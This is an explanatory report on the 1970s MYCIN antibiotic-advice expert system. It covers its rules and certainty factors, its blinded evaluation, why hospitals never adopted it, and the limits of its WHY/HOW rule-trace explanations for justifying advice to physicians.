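# Explanation in the MYCIN medical expert system and the reasons physicians need

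## What MYCIN was and why hospitals did not use it

MYCIN was a computer program that advised physicians on antibiotics for patients with severe infections. Researchers at Stanford University built it in the 1970s. It was an early expert system, a program that applies a large store of specialist knowledge to problems people normally take to a specialist. A physician sat at a terminal and typed answers to a series of questions about the patient. The program then listed the organisms most likely to be causing the infection and recommended drugs and doses. During the session, the physician could type WHY to learn the purpose of a question, or HOW to learn the grounds for a conclusion, and MYCIN would display the rules involved.

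In a blinded test, MYCIN's prescriptions were rated about as highly as those of Stanford's own infectious disease faculty, yet no hospital ever used it routinely. This report focuses on the rules MYCIN displayed to explain its advice. A physician who acts on advice is responsible for what happens to the patient. A list of the rules a program used may or may not give the physician a reason to think the advice is right.

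### The project

Work on MYCIN began in the spring of 1972, according to the preface of *Rule-Based Expert Systems*, the 1984 book in which Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe reviewed the project and reprinted its main papers. Buchanan was a computer scientist. Shortliffe was a medical student who had discovered artificial intelligence through a computer science course, and he described the program in his 1974 doctoral dissertation. Stanley Cohen, Stanford's chief of clinical pharmacology, and Stanton Axline, an infectious disease physician, supplied the early medical knowledge. The program's name is an ending shared by many antibiotics, such as erythromycin.

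*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* reports that the group first planned a monitor that would check physicians' prescriptions and warn of bad ones, using data from the pharmacy, laboratory and bacteriology computers. The group soon saw that such a monitor would have to be expert in choosing antibiotics, and that a program with that expertise could act as a consultant and advise physicians directly. Having physicians type in the data also saved the group from linking three computers, but it caused problems later.

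Physicians often prescribed antibiotics badly. In a 1972 study cited in the same chapter, Roberts and Visconti followed 1,035 consecutive admissions to a community hospital, where a panel of physicians and pharmacists judged only 13% of the antibiotic treatments rational and 66% clearly irrational. Prescribing is difficult partly because a laboratory usually needs 24 to 48 hours or more to identify an organism from a culture, and a very sick patient cannot wait that long. The physician has to work out from partial evidence which organisms are likely, then pick drugs that cover the most probable and the most dangerous. MYCIN did this first for bacteremia (bacteria in the blood) and later for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord.

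### Rules, certainty factors and backward chaining

The builders wrote most of MYCIN's medical knowledge as if-then rules, about 200 of them in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. One short rule, Rule 009, is that if an organism is gram-negative and a coccus (a spherical bacterium), then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*, the genus that includes the cause of meningococcal meningitis. The Gram stain is a dye test that sorts bacteria into two broad groups, gram-negative and gram-positive. The program draws a rule's conclusion only when every condition in the "if" part holds.

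The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from -1 to +1 that expresses how strongly the evidence counts for or against a conclusion. At +1 the conclusion is certain, at -1 it is ruled out, and at 0 there is no evidence or the evidence balances. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* sets out the arithmetic. Physicians could attach a whole number from -10 to +10 to an answer, which the program divided by ten. If a physician is sure of the stain but enters "coccus (7)" for the shape, the program takes the lower certainty, 0.7, for the whole "if" part and multiplies it by the rule's own 0.8, giving *Neisseria* 0.56. If another rule supports *Neisseria* with strength Y, the program combines it with the existing figure X as X + Y(1 − X), which moves towards 1 without passing it. The program treats anything at 0.2 or below as not known, so two rules worth 0.1 each, which combine to 0.19,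 are not enough.

For evidence that supports a hypothesis, a certainty factor is roughly the share of the remaining distance to certainty that the evidence covers. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of *Rule-Based Expert Systems*, gives the nearest equivalent in probabilities as (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)). A factor of 0.8 therefore does not mean an 80% probability. Evidence that raises a hypothesis from 10% to 82%, for example, would have a factor of 0.8. The builders came to think this reading was too simple, because the physicians who supplied the numbers had also considered the danger of leaving an organism untreated. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, agrees that many of the factors mix likelihood with costs and benefits. A physician who sees "0.8" beside a rule therefore cannot tell how much of it reflects likelihood.

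MYCIN decided which rules to try by backward chaining. It started from a goal, found the rules that could settle it, and then looked for the facts those rules needed. The top goal was to choose a therapy, which Rule 092 covered. To apply Rule 092, the program first had to establish whether any organism required treatment. Rule 090 could settle this if the organism was associated with significant disease. Several rules helped determine significance, including Rule 038, which stated that an organism from a normally sterile part of the body was probably significant. No rule could determine where a culture came from, so the program asked the physician.

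The same procedure eventually leads to Rule 009. The laboratory may have already identified the organism, so the program first asks for its identity. If the physician answers "unknown", the program collects the rules that bear on identity, including Rule 009, which requires the organism's stain and shape. It tries every relevant rule, even after one succeeds, because few are conclusive on their own.

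Backward chaining was practical for the builders because the program controlled the conversation and asked narrow questions. It only had to interpret answers of a word or two, not free descriptions of a patient, and it could display a rule behind nearly every question. However, physicians could not volunteer information, so one who knew the decisive fact at the start had to wait for the program to ask about it.

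### Gorry's demand

In 1973, when the first journal article on MYCIN came out, Gorry published an essay on the M.I.T. group's program for diagnosing acute kidney failure. That program made good decisions using decision analysis, a method that weighs the probabilities and values of outcomes. Gorry thought a clinical assistant needed to do more. If experts were to use and improve a program directly, it "must be able to explain the reasons for its actions" in terms a physician could understand. It should show the steps of its deduction and the facts behind them, so that the expert could correct any that were wrong.

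Gorry was writing about experts who would repair the program. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the MYCIN group extended the demand for explanation to ordinary users because a physician who acts on a consultant's advice is morally and legally responsible for the result. The physician therefore has to see why the advice suits the patient, and sometimes needs persuading that it does. This goes further than Gorry's demand, since an expert looking for a faulty step needs to see the steps, but a physician deciding whether to give a drug needs grounds for thinking they are sound.

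MYCIN's explanation facility began as a debugging command that Shortliffe added to print the current rule in LISP, the system's programming language. At the weekly meetings, the group realised that showing a physician the same rule in English would partly justify the question MYCIN was asking. They spent much of the next two years extending this early command, which they later conceded had not met Gorry's criteria.

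*The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* reproduces the group's 1974 list of seven prerequisites for physicians' acceptance, and explanation is only one of them. The first two are that a program should answer a need physicians recognise, and that it should be fast, accessible and simple for a novice. The fourth is that it should explain enough of its reasoning for the physician to decide whether to follow its advice.

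### The blinded evaluation

The group tested the quality of MYCIN's advice three times. *The Problem of Evaluation* describes the first two studies, in which infectious disease specialists reviewed its advice on 15 bacteremia cases and approved about 75% of it. Nobody knew whether that was good, because nobody had measured how often specialists approve of each other's advice. The reviewers also knew they were judging a computer, and they seemed to hold it to a stricter standard than they would a human consultant.

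Yu, Fagan and colleagues dealt with both problems in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, first published in 1979. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods deliberately chose ten varied and difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. (*Major Lessons from This Work* calls the cases randomly selected, which does not match the paper.) For each case, the study included MYCIN's prescription and nine human ones. Five came from Stanford infectious disease faculty, one each from a research fellow, a resident and a medical student, and the ninth was the treatment the patient had received. Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then judged every prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. With ten cases and eight evaluators, each prescriber received 80 ratings.

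| Prescriber | Ratings of equivalent or acceptable (of 80) | Cases acceptable to a majority (of 10) | Cases where a treatable organism went uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
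| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but its lead over the best faculty member was two ratings out of eighty, on ten cases. Yu and colleagues report a statistical test that rejects the hypothesis that all ten prescribers were equally good (p < 0.01). That result is unsurprising, since the group included a student who scored 30%, and it does not show that MYCIN beat the specialists. The results support only the claim that MYCIN was about as good as the Stanford faculty. The five faculty members averaged 55.5%, which also shows how much specialists disagree. In one of the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone for meningococcal meningitis. Four of the eight evaluators had chosen the same treatment, and the other four wanted a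 second drug as well.

The study did not test MYCIN's explanations. The evaluators saw a clinical summary of each patient and ten prescriptions, in random order and a standard format that disguised who had written them. They did not know that one prescriber was a computer program, and they could not read its rules or question it. The study also did not test what MYCIN was like to use, because the consultations ran from prepared case summaries and no busy physician had to work through one at a bedside. Yu and colleagues said that acceptability to practising physicians, effects on patient care, cost and legal implications remained open questions.

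### Why it stayed out of the hospital

MYCIN's builders had intended to try it on the wards but never did, and by late 1978 they had stopped developing it. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the 1984 book, gives their fullest account of why. Axline and Yu were both leaving Stanford, money for extending the medical knowledge was hard to find, and the computer scientists had begun to see design flaws that they would rather fix in a new system. The builders say they could have gone ahead despite these problems, since the program worked and a clinical test would have taken little extra effort. They held back because they were convinced that physicians would find MYCIN unacceptable "for mundane reasons" that had nothing to do with the quality of its decisions.

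The first reason was that physicians did not feel they needed MYCIN. Studies showed widespread misuse of antibiotics, but individual practitioners seemed satisfied with their own ways of choosing them.

Using MYCIN would also have been a lot of work. A physician thinking of starting an antibiotic would have had to find a free terminal, log on, and type answers to 50 or 60 questions, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*. Many of those answers were laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. The builders had considered connecting the machines but decided against it, partly because MYCIN ran on a shared research computer that could not offer reliable service anyway. When that computer was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes or an hour. Physicians also disliked typing and could more easily telephone a specialist.

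Moving MYCIN to a machine of its own was impractical because the program depended on Interlisp, a version of LISP that ran on large, expensive computers. The group had just watched a colleague put great effort into rewriting another Stanford program in a different language, and they were unwilling to do the same without some assurance that people would use the result. Within five years, a new generation of cephalosporins, a family of antibiotics, had changed the treatment of several common infections, and MYCIN's rules did not cover these drugs.

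All of this comes from MYCIN's builders, who were mostly predicting that physicians would reject the program and acted on that prediction. The explanation is also fairly convenient for them, because it blames terminals and cables rather than the reasoning they designed. However, their next program gives some indication of whether they were right.

### What they changed in ONCOCIN

ONCOCIN helped physicians give chemotherapy according to protocols, the detailed plans of experimental cancer treatments. Its builders chose the field partly because they could apply the lessons of MYCIN there. They began the design in July 1979 by studying how information moved through Stanford's oncology clinic, and the program went into limited use there in May 1981.

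The main change was that ONCOCIN replaced an existing task instead of adding a new one. Oncologists already filled in a paper flow sheet at each visit, and ONCOCIN put the same sheet on a screen. They could complete it in any order and leave most items blank. They entered data on a 21-key pad, with digits arranged as on a push-button telephone, instead of a typewriter keyboard. A fast display program accepted the data while a separate program worked out the treatment, so the recommendation was usually ready when the physician finished typing. A session took five to seven minutes.

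Physicians still made the same sort of complaint. They were annoyed when the program interrupted them with extra questions, so the builders moved those questions further down the sheet and made them optional. The program also required physicians to justify even small departures from its recommended dose, such as those made to suit a different pill size, so the builders had to define ranges within which it would accept changes without justification. One of the most popular additions, which was unrelated to the program's advice, printed the progress note that physicians otherwise had to dictate.

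ONCOCIN still explained its advice. A field on the screen briefly justified whichever dose the cursor was on, and the group was experimenting with a version that criticised the physician's own plan. We therefore cannot tell how much of its acceptance was due to convenience and how much to explanation. The evidence also comes from one clinic, where some of the oncologists had helped to design the system. Still, physicians used it once it fitted into their working day, as the builders' account of MYCIN would lead us to expect.

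### Distrust and liability

A popular explanation is that physicians did not trust MYCIN, or that hospitals feared lawsuits if it made a mistake. There is some evidence for both. *Major Lessons from This Work* mentions legal liability and professional pride, and says that the consultation format put physicians in the undesirable position of asking a machine for help, which in medicine "is difficult to sell". The harsher marking in the early evaluations also looks like distrust, although it came from specialists grading the program, not from physicians declining to use it.

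But liability comes up there as a reason physicians would need explanations, since a physician who prescribes without understanding the alternatives may be negligent. The builders do not list it among their reasons for abandoning the ward trial, and they describe no lawyer, hospital or regulator stepping in. The program never reached the point at which physicians on a ward could refuse it, so distrust could at most have been part of what the builders expected to face.

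For the same reason, the builders' accounts record no physician who rejected MYCIN because of its explanations. The recorded complaints from physicians who tried the program during development concern such things as the order of its questions. Among the features that "could antagonize physicians," the builders themselves listed a view into the program's reasoning that was too narrow and unclear for a physician to see quickly why it reasoned as it did. This is a serious criticism, but it comes from the designers and is not evidence of what users did.

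The opposite claim, that the explanations would have won physicians over, is just as untested. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues assume that people are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. A 1980 survey of physicians later supported this assumption, but it measured opinions. The builders acknowledged that they had relied on their intuitions and that proof would have required controlled studies of a working system in a clinic.

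## How MYCIN answered the questions WHY and HOW

When a physician typed WHY or HOW, MYCIN displayed a rule trace, which showed the rules it had used or was trying to use and how they led to a question or conclusion. It assembled these explanations during the consultation from its rules, a stock of English phrases, and a record of what it had done so far.

### From RULE to WHY and HOW

Shortliffe's debugging command, RULE, showed a physician which conclusion the answer to a question would support, but not why the program needed that conclusion. Randall Davis, a member of the project, removed this limit while building TEIRESIAS, a companion program that helped experts inspect and correct MYCIN's rules. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, he turned RULE into WHY, which a physician could repeat to follow the reasoning up to the consultation's top goal. He also added HOW, which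 went back down through the rules behind a conclusion. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a June 1978 session in which the list of options still includes RULE for users who want only the current rule.

Davis explains the design in *Explanation* (1980), a chapter on TEIRESIAS. He made the use of a single rule the smallest event the program would explain, so explanations left out the LISP operations inside a rule. He then changed MYCIN to record each attempt to use a rule, and organised the record around the program's goals, which people can follow without knowing anything about programming. Asking WHY moves the explanation up from a goal to the one above it, and asking HOW moves it down.

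Davis ranked accuracy above clarity and ease of use in MYCIN's explanations. Experts could not have used a flattering account to find the program's faults, though he describes a temptation to "dress things up just a bit" where its behaviour was unimpressive.

### The history tree

MYCIN's builders called its record of a consultation the history tree. Each node is a goal, such as finding the identity of ORGANISM-1, the program's name for the first organism from a culture. The node lists any question the program asked and the rules it tried, and records whether each rule succeeded or which condition made it fail. When a rule needs a missing fact, finding that fact becomes a new goal, which is placed below the goal the rule was meant to settle.

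Scott and colleagues print part of one tree, with the identity of ORGANISM-1 at the top. MYCIN asked the physician for the identity in question 7 and then tried its rules, including Rule 009, which failed, and Rule 003, which succeeded. (The published tree shows Rule 009 failing at its first condition, a gram-negative stain. ORGANISM-1 is gram-negative, so the rule must have failed at its second condition, that the organism is a coccus.) Rule 003 required the organism's category, the broader group it belongs to, so that goal is below identity in the tree. Rule 037 could settle the category, but it depended on whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. No rule could determine that, so MYCIN asked the physician in question 15.

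### Turning rules into English

The program could translate its rules because they were uniform. *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977), the original paper on the facility, reports about 400 rules built from only 60 basic functions. Rule 009, the rule for *Neisseria*, uses three of them. In LISP, its first condition is `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)`, which checks whether the gram stain of the organism under discussion is gram-negative. Its conclusion is `(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)`. TALLY stands for the certainty of the rule's conditions, and 800 is the rule's own certainty factor of 0.8, in thousandths.

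Each function and medical attribute has an English phrase with gaps that the program fills. According to Shortliffe, the usual pattern names an attribute, an object and a value, as in "the gram stain of the organism is gramneg". Attributes with yes-or-no answers need their own wording, because the usual pattern would give "the febrile of patient-1 is yes". The program also puts the strength of a conclusion into words. A certainty factor of 0.8 or more becomes "strongly suggestive evidence", one of at least 0.4 but below 0.8 becomes "suggestive evidence", and anything lower becomes "weakly suggestive evidence". Shortliffe acknowledges that the resulting English can be stilted.

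Other templates described what each position in a function held. In CONCLUDE, for example, the third position held the value. To find every rule that could identify *Neisseria*, the program took the rules about identity and kept those with NEISSERIA in that position. The templates saved the experts work, because a new rule built from the existing functions needed no separate explanation. The explanation also reflected the computation, because the program translated the same rule that it ran.

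### Question 15, step by step

In question 15, MYCIN asks whether the patient acquired the infection with ORGANISM-1 in hospital. If the physician types WHY, MYCIN first restates the physician's question as why it is important to know this. It then states its goal, which is to determine the organism's category, and displays Rule 037, separating the conditions already met from the one still to be checked. The organism is already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). The remaining condition is that the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital. If that also holds, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria that includes *E. coli*. MYCIN also displays the rule's other conclusion, weakly suggestive evidence (0.1) for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

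A second WHY moves up one goal. MYCIN needs the category to determine the organism's identity using Rule 003. One condition of the rule is already met, because the blood culture came from a sterile source. The other is that the organism matches at least one member of its category in its need for oxygen and pattern of growth. If it does, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.9) for each matching member. More WHYs would continue towards the choice of therapy. In the 1978 session, a second WHY at a question about burns went straight to Rule 092, the rule for the whole consultation.

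Each line of these displays has a number, which the physician can use with HOW. Line 1.3 is the statement that ORGANISM-1 is facultative. In reply to HOW 1.3, MYCIN reports that Rule 027 gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (growing without oxygen). Line 1.1 is the gram stain, and the reply to HOW 1.1 is "You said so", with a reference to question 11. A physician who keeps asking HOW eventually reaches the answers they gave MYCIN themselves.

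The physician can also ask HOW about goals MYCIN has not yet settled. In an example from Davis, the physician asks how MYCIN is deciding which organisms the therapy should cover. The reply lists one rule in use, one that has already produced a conclusion, and one MYCIN will try later. Before listing a future rule, MYCIN checks its conditions against the answers so far and omits the rule if any condition is already known to be false.

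A physician might enter "blood" as the site of a culture and later see a rule about sites that are normally sterile. If MYCIN answered HOW with only "You said so", the physician might object that they had never said the site was sterile, so the program also printed its list of sterile sites. MYCIN asked certain standard questions, such as the site of a culture, without waiting for a rule to need the answer, so it had no current rule to display in response to WHY. Instead, it counted the rules that used the fact and called the fact "very important", "significant" or "relevant" to particular goals.

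### Asking questions in ordinary English

Physicians could type questions in ordinary English after MYCIN had given its advice, or interrupt a consultation to ask them by typing QA. Shortliffe wrote the first version of this question answerer. Kenneth Colby, who was working on a conversational program called PARRY at Stanford, had persuaded him to look for keywords rather than try to make the program understand English in general. Carli Scott then extended the question answerer as a master's project.

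The program had a dictionary of about 1,400 words common in infectious disease and about 50 patterns for recognising types of question. Scott and colleagues show how it handles the question "When do you decide that an organism is a contaminant?" The program first replaces words with standard synonyms, so "decide" becomes "conclude". A pattern then identifies the question as a request for rules. Next, the program scores the medical attributes that the words might refer to and keeps the highest-scoring one, which is whether an organism is a contaminant. Finally, it lists ten rules that draw conclusions about contamination and offers to print them. The first, Rule 006, concludes that an organism is probably a contaminant if it came from a sterile source and is definitely one of three named bacteria.

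The physician had to name the organism, culture or patient in any question about a particular consultation. If a question contained no name such as ORGANISM-1, the program treated it as a question about its general knowledge. Otherwise, it could answer questions of five types:

- what value it had found for some attribute
- how it knew that value
- how it had used the value
- why it had not tried to find out the value
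- what a particular rule had contributed

MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion. Suppose a physician asks why MYCIN ruled out *Streptococcus* for ORGANISM-1. The program finds every rule that could have concluded *Streptococcus*, in this case only Rule 033, and looks it up in the history tree. It replies that the rule did not succeed and offers to explain the failure. Rule 033 requires the organism to be a coccus, and the program had already recorded that condition as false. If the physician then asks why the organism is not a coccus, MYCIN replies that the organism is definitely a rod, which excludes every other shape.

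In a more complicated case, MYCIN did not use Rule 112 because doing so would have been circular. To identify the organism, the program followed other rules to a prior organism, then to the current organism's need for oxygen, and then to its category. Rule 112 could have supplied the category, but only if the program already had the identity. MYCIN can print this whole loop if the physician asks.

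### The evidence for E. coli

If a physician asks how MYCIN knows that ORGANISM-1 is *E. coli*, the program lists Rule 021 with 0.47, Rule 084 with 0.55 and Rule 003 with 0.74. It adds that the physician gave *E. coli* a certainty of 0.3 in answer to question 9. The numbers beside the rules are cumulative. For example, 0.55 is the certainty MYCIN had reached after using Rule 084, not the amount that rule contributed.

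In the combining formula Z = X + Y(1 − X), evidence of strength Y raises the certainty from X to Z. Each rule's contribution is therefore Y = (Z − X) / (1 − X).

The answer for Rule 021 depends on whether the program had already counted the physician's 0.3. The display lists the 0.3 last, but adding it last would have made the total 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.26, or about 0.82, and MYCIN reports *E. coli* at 0.74 elsewhere in the session. The program therefore either counted the 0.3 first or ignored it. Shortliffe's description implies that it came first, because MYCIN stores a physician's answer in the same way as its own conclusions and then combines later evidence with it. The timing is also consistent with this, since Rule 021 did not produce its conclusion until after question 20.

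| Source of evidence | Certainty afterwards (Z) | Increase | Strength of this evidence (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's answer to question 9 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Rule 021 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Rule 084 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Rule 003 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.42 |

MYCIN does not display the last two columns, and a physician could easily misjudge them by eye. Rule 003's evidence was about 1.7 times as strong as Rule 021's, but it raised the total by only slightly more because the total was already closer to 1. If Rule 003 had come directly after the physician's answer, it would have added about 0.30, and the final total would still have been 0.74.

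The 0.74 also includes the physician's own suspicion. The three rules alone would have given about 0.63. A physician who entered a suspicion and then read 0.74 might take the whole figure as independent support for it. The trace contains the information needed to avoid this mistake, but a reader must know the formula to use it.

MYCIN calculated Rule 003's contribution of 0.42 by multiplying the rule's certainty factor by the certainty of its conditions. If the certainty factor was 0.9, as in the question 15 example, the certainty of the conditions was only about 0.47. That would explain why such a strong rule did not raise the total further, but the display omits the certainty of the conditions.

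MYCIN used a different formula for conflicting evidence, which the group changed in about 1977. In Davis's version of the question 15 example, one rule gives 0.8 for the organism being facultative and another gives 0.2 against. MYCIN subtracted the second from the first and reported 0.6. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* explains that subtraction let a single contrary rule cancel almost any amount of support. Eight or nine favourable rules could bring a conclusion to 0.999, and one contrary rule of 0.8 would then reduce it to 0.199, just under the level at which MYCIN treated something as known. Bill van Melle's revised formula divides the difference by one minus the smaller of the two strengths. This changes the 0.199 to 0.995, and would change the 0.6 in Davis's example to 0.75.

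According to the same chapter, supporting evidence moves quickly towards 1 even when each rule is weak. Ten rules worth 0.3 each would produce 0.97 by the formula. Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, later described the method's theoretical and practical limits and favoured belief networks, a similar representation with a firm basis in probability theory. A trace can therefore report 0.74 correctly even if the method that produced it is unsound.

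### What the trace was good for

The trace's main strength is that, for most of the diagnostic reasoning, it shows a physician the steps that produced the result. MYCIN displays the rules it ran, and the history tree records what happened to them. However, Davis notes that the first eight or nine questions of a consultation use non-standard mechanisms, which can puzzle a user who asks about them. Some of the builders had also written rules to exploit details of how the program worked, and an explanation in terms of goals and rules leaves those details out.

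HOW made mistakes in the input easy to find. If a physician had entered the wrong gram stain, HOW would lead back to "You said so" and the number of the question. The physician could then enter CHANGE and that number to answer the question again. The program had to reconsider the patient from the beginning after a change, which could be slow.

The trace also helped experts find faulty or missing rules. In Davis's example, the patient is a 34-year-old man with a gram-negative rod in his blood, acquired outside hospital. MYCIN suggests *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert replies that *Pseudomonas* should not be listed and that *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a type of *Proteus* are missing. TEIRESIAS starts with the unwanted organism and displays the rule responsible, Rule 184, which gives weak evidence for *Pseudomonas* when the organism's category is unknown.

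The expert then asks HOW the program established that the category was unknown. Two rules could have determined the category, but both failed. Rule 050 applies only to hospital-acquired infections, and Rule 116 requires meningitis, among other conditions. The expert concludes that MYCIN should have been able to determine the category and starts to enter a new rule. Rule 037, as shown in the question 15 example, covers this kind of patient.

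Davis had created the fault himself by deleting a rule, so that one case could illustrate every feature. The example shows how an expert could use the trace, but not how often experts succeeded or how much time they saved. TEIRESIAS could list the rules that had failed, but an expert who knew about bacteria had to recognize that a rule was missing. In ordinary consultations the program left failed rules out of its replies to HOW, because Davis thought most users would not find them useful.

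In *Explanation and dialogue*, a review of later work, Gilbert (1989) similarly argued that displays of this kind help people debug a program's knowledge but have limited value for most users.

### Limits of the form

The trace explained least about the choice of drugs, the part of the advice that a physician would carry out. Some rules affected this choice, but complex LISP code made much of the final selection, balancing coverage against side effects and the number of drugs. Davis calls this the most serious gap in what WHY and HOW could explain. The group later added ways to examine the choice. In the 1978 session, the user rejects ampicillin, and MYCIN offers a second prescription and compares the two prescriptions drug by drug.

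Even where the trace did apply, an explanation usually covered only one rule. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, observe that to understand the overall reasoning, a user had to ask for every rule involved. Scott and colleagues print an exchange in which a user asks whether MYCIN found out about a patient's blood count. MYCIN replies that it never needed to, and mentions Rule 109. That rule would have helped decide whether the organism was a contaminant, a question MYCIN also had no reason to ask. The user has to ask two more questions to learn that one of the rules that might have used this information, Rule 159, failed because MYCIN did not suspect a particular bacterium. Scott and colleagues acknowledge that the first reply was not complete in itself.

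Answers to HOW could be just as fragmentary. In the 1978 session, the user asks how MYCIN established that a case of meningitis was bacterial, and receives seven rule numbers with figures between 0.19 and 0.98, but not the contents of any of the rules.

Davis let users request a summary by typing a number after WHY. WHY 4, for instance, covered four-tenths of the distance to the top goal in one answer. The program measured distance by the negative logarithm of each rule's certainty factor, so a definitional rule with a factor of 1 added nothing and a weaker rule added more. In Davis's example, WHY 4 reduces three rules with factors of 0.9, 1 and 0.9 to a single sentence, which the user can expand with EXPLAIN. Davis admits that the measure had no formal justification and ignored what the user already knew. Wallis and Shortliffe report that people seldom used the feature, and attribute this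 to the need to request it with a number.

The question answerer also kept no record of the conversation, so users had to specify the organism and the attribute in every question, even a follow-up. For WHY questions, however, the program kept track of how far up the chain of reasoning the user had moved, until the user typed FORGET.

WHY had only one meaning in MYCIN. The builders knew that users might mean something else, so the program restated each WHY before answering it. Users could then see when the restatement differed from what they meant, but they had no way to ask their intended question. When the group later reviewed poor answers, they found simple questions that could mean four or five things, depending on what the user knew and what had come before. A physician who typed WHY might have wanted to know why the program was asking now, or why it had not asked about something else.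 They might also have accepted that MYCIN was using Rule 037 and wanted to know why anyone should believe the rule.

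## Why citing a rule does not justify it

MYCIN could not tell a physician why anyone should believe Rule 037. Typing WHY again only brought up the next rule. Two researchers explained this gap in the early 1980s. Clancey had helped to develop MYCIN's question answerer, and William Swartout had worked at M.I.T. on a program that recommended doses of a heart drug. Neither of them numbered the steps of the argument, but together they support this version:

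1. A rule trace can cite only what the program has stored.
2. A rule can work even if nobody has stored the reason for it.
3. A physician who doubts some advice sometimes needs grounds for the rule behind it, or needs to know when that rule fails.
4. Therefore a trace can be accurate and still leave the doubt untouched.

The first premise follows from how MYCIN built its displays from its rules and the history tree. However many times a physician typed WHY or HOW, MYCIN could not show a reason that was missing from both.

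Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* supports the second premise with a comparison to baking. A cook can follow a recipe and bake a good cake without knowing why it includes baking powder. Programmers likewise need medical reasons while they write a program, but the program can run without those reasons. M.I.T.'s Digitalis Therapy Advisor reduced the dose of digitalis for patients with high blood calcium. It could report in English that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75, but it could not explain why high calcium called for a lower dose. High calcium, like digitalis, makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, so the two together are dangerous. Swartout later built a program called XPLAIN to keep such reasons.

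Some direct evidence supports the third premise. In the spring of 1979, Swartout asked medical students and fellows to run the Digitalis Advisor and say aloud any questions they had, which he tried to answer himself. Some asked how the program had calculated a figure, and a trace could have shown this. But one user read the recommendations and asked why the dose should go down temporarily. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis. He did not analyse the sessions formally. The sessions show that people with medical training do ask for justifications, but not how often they ask or what they do when they get no answer.

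### Teaching the rules to students

Clancey came to the problem through GUIDON, a program he built to teach MYCIN's rules to medical students. In *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring*, he describes how the student played the consultant, asking for facts about a patient and proposing likely organisms. GUIDON compared the student's questions and conclusions with MYCIN's work on the same case, and could discuss the rules involved.

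Clancey had expected to reuse MYCIN's explanation facility and was surprised by how little it could do for a student. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* gives a reason. A physician who already knows a rule may only need a reminder of it, but a student has nothing to be reminded of. The students needed what Clancey called support knowledge, the facts that show why a rule's conclusion follows from its conditions. (They also needed strategic knowledge, the plan behind the order of the questions.)

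An obvious remedy is to write the reasons down, as the group did for some rules. Rule 578 gives suggestive evidence (0.5) for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* in patients who have bacterial meningitis and serious burns but no organisms visible on the stain. Victor Yu, the physician who wrote the rule, added a paragraph explaining that the surface of a severe burn is sterile at first, but gram-negative bacteria dominate it by the third day and have invaded the tissue well below by the fifth. Yu also cited a five-year study of burned patients, published in 1971.

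Yu's paragraph gives a physician grounds for believing the rule and a source to check, but GUIDON stored it as a block of text and could not reason with it. Swartout points out that people can change a program's code and its prepared text separately, so nothing guarantees that the two agree. If someone had raised Rule 578's certainty factor from 0.5 to 0.9, Yu's paragraph would have stayed the same. Prepared text also covers only the questions its author thought of.

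### The hidden steps of the tetracycline rule

Clancey's main example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under 8 years old. The rule gives an age and a prohibition. Clancey fills in the steps between them:

1. Tetracycline binds to calcium in a child's growing bones and teeth.
2. The deposits discolour the teeth.
3. Discoloured teeth are an undesirable change in the body.
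4. The physician should therefore not give the drug.

The first two steps concern chemistry and anatomy, while the third is a judgement about appearance. The fourth also depends on weighing the harm to the teeth against the benefit of the drug, which the chain leaves out. The result is usually the same, because another antibiotic will do. According to Clancey, such rules are short because their hidden steps rarely change from one patient to the next, so nobody needs to go through them each time.

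The age limit also has a reason. *Doxycycline for Malaria Chemoprophylaxis and Treatment*, a report from an expert meeting of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), explains that almost all teeth except the wisdom teeth have formed their enamel by age 8. The stain is permanent because a tooth stops exchanging calcium once it has hardened. Some experts would set the limit at 12, so the cutoff at 8 is based more on convenience than on biology.

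Suppose a six-year-old has a dangerous infection and tetracycline is the best drug for it. The rule still forbids the drug. A physician who knows only the rule has no basis for deciding whether to make an exception, but one who also knows the steps behind it can see that the drug will harm the child's teeth and that the infection may kill the child, and can break the rule deliberately. Clancey (1982) argues in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that experts can violate a rule in unusual cases because they can reason about its justification.

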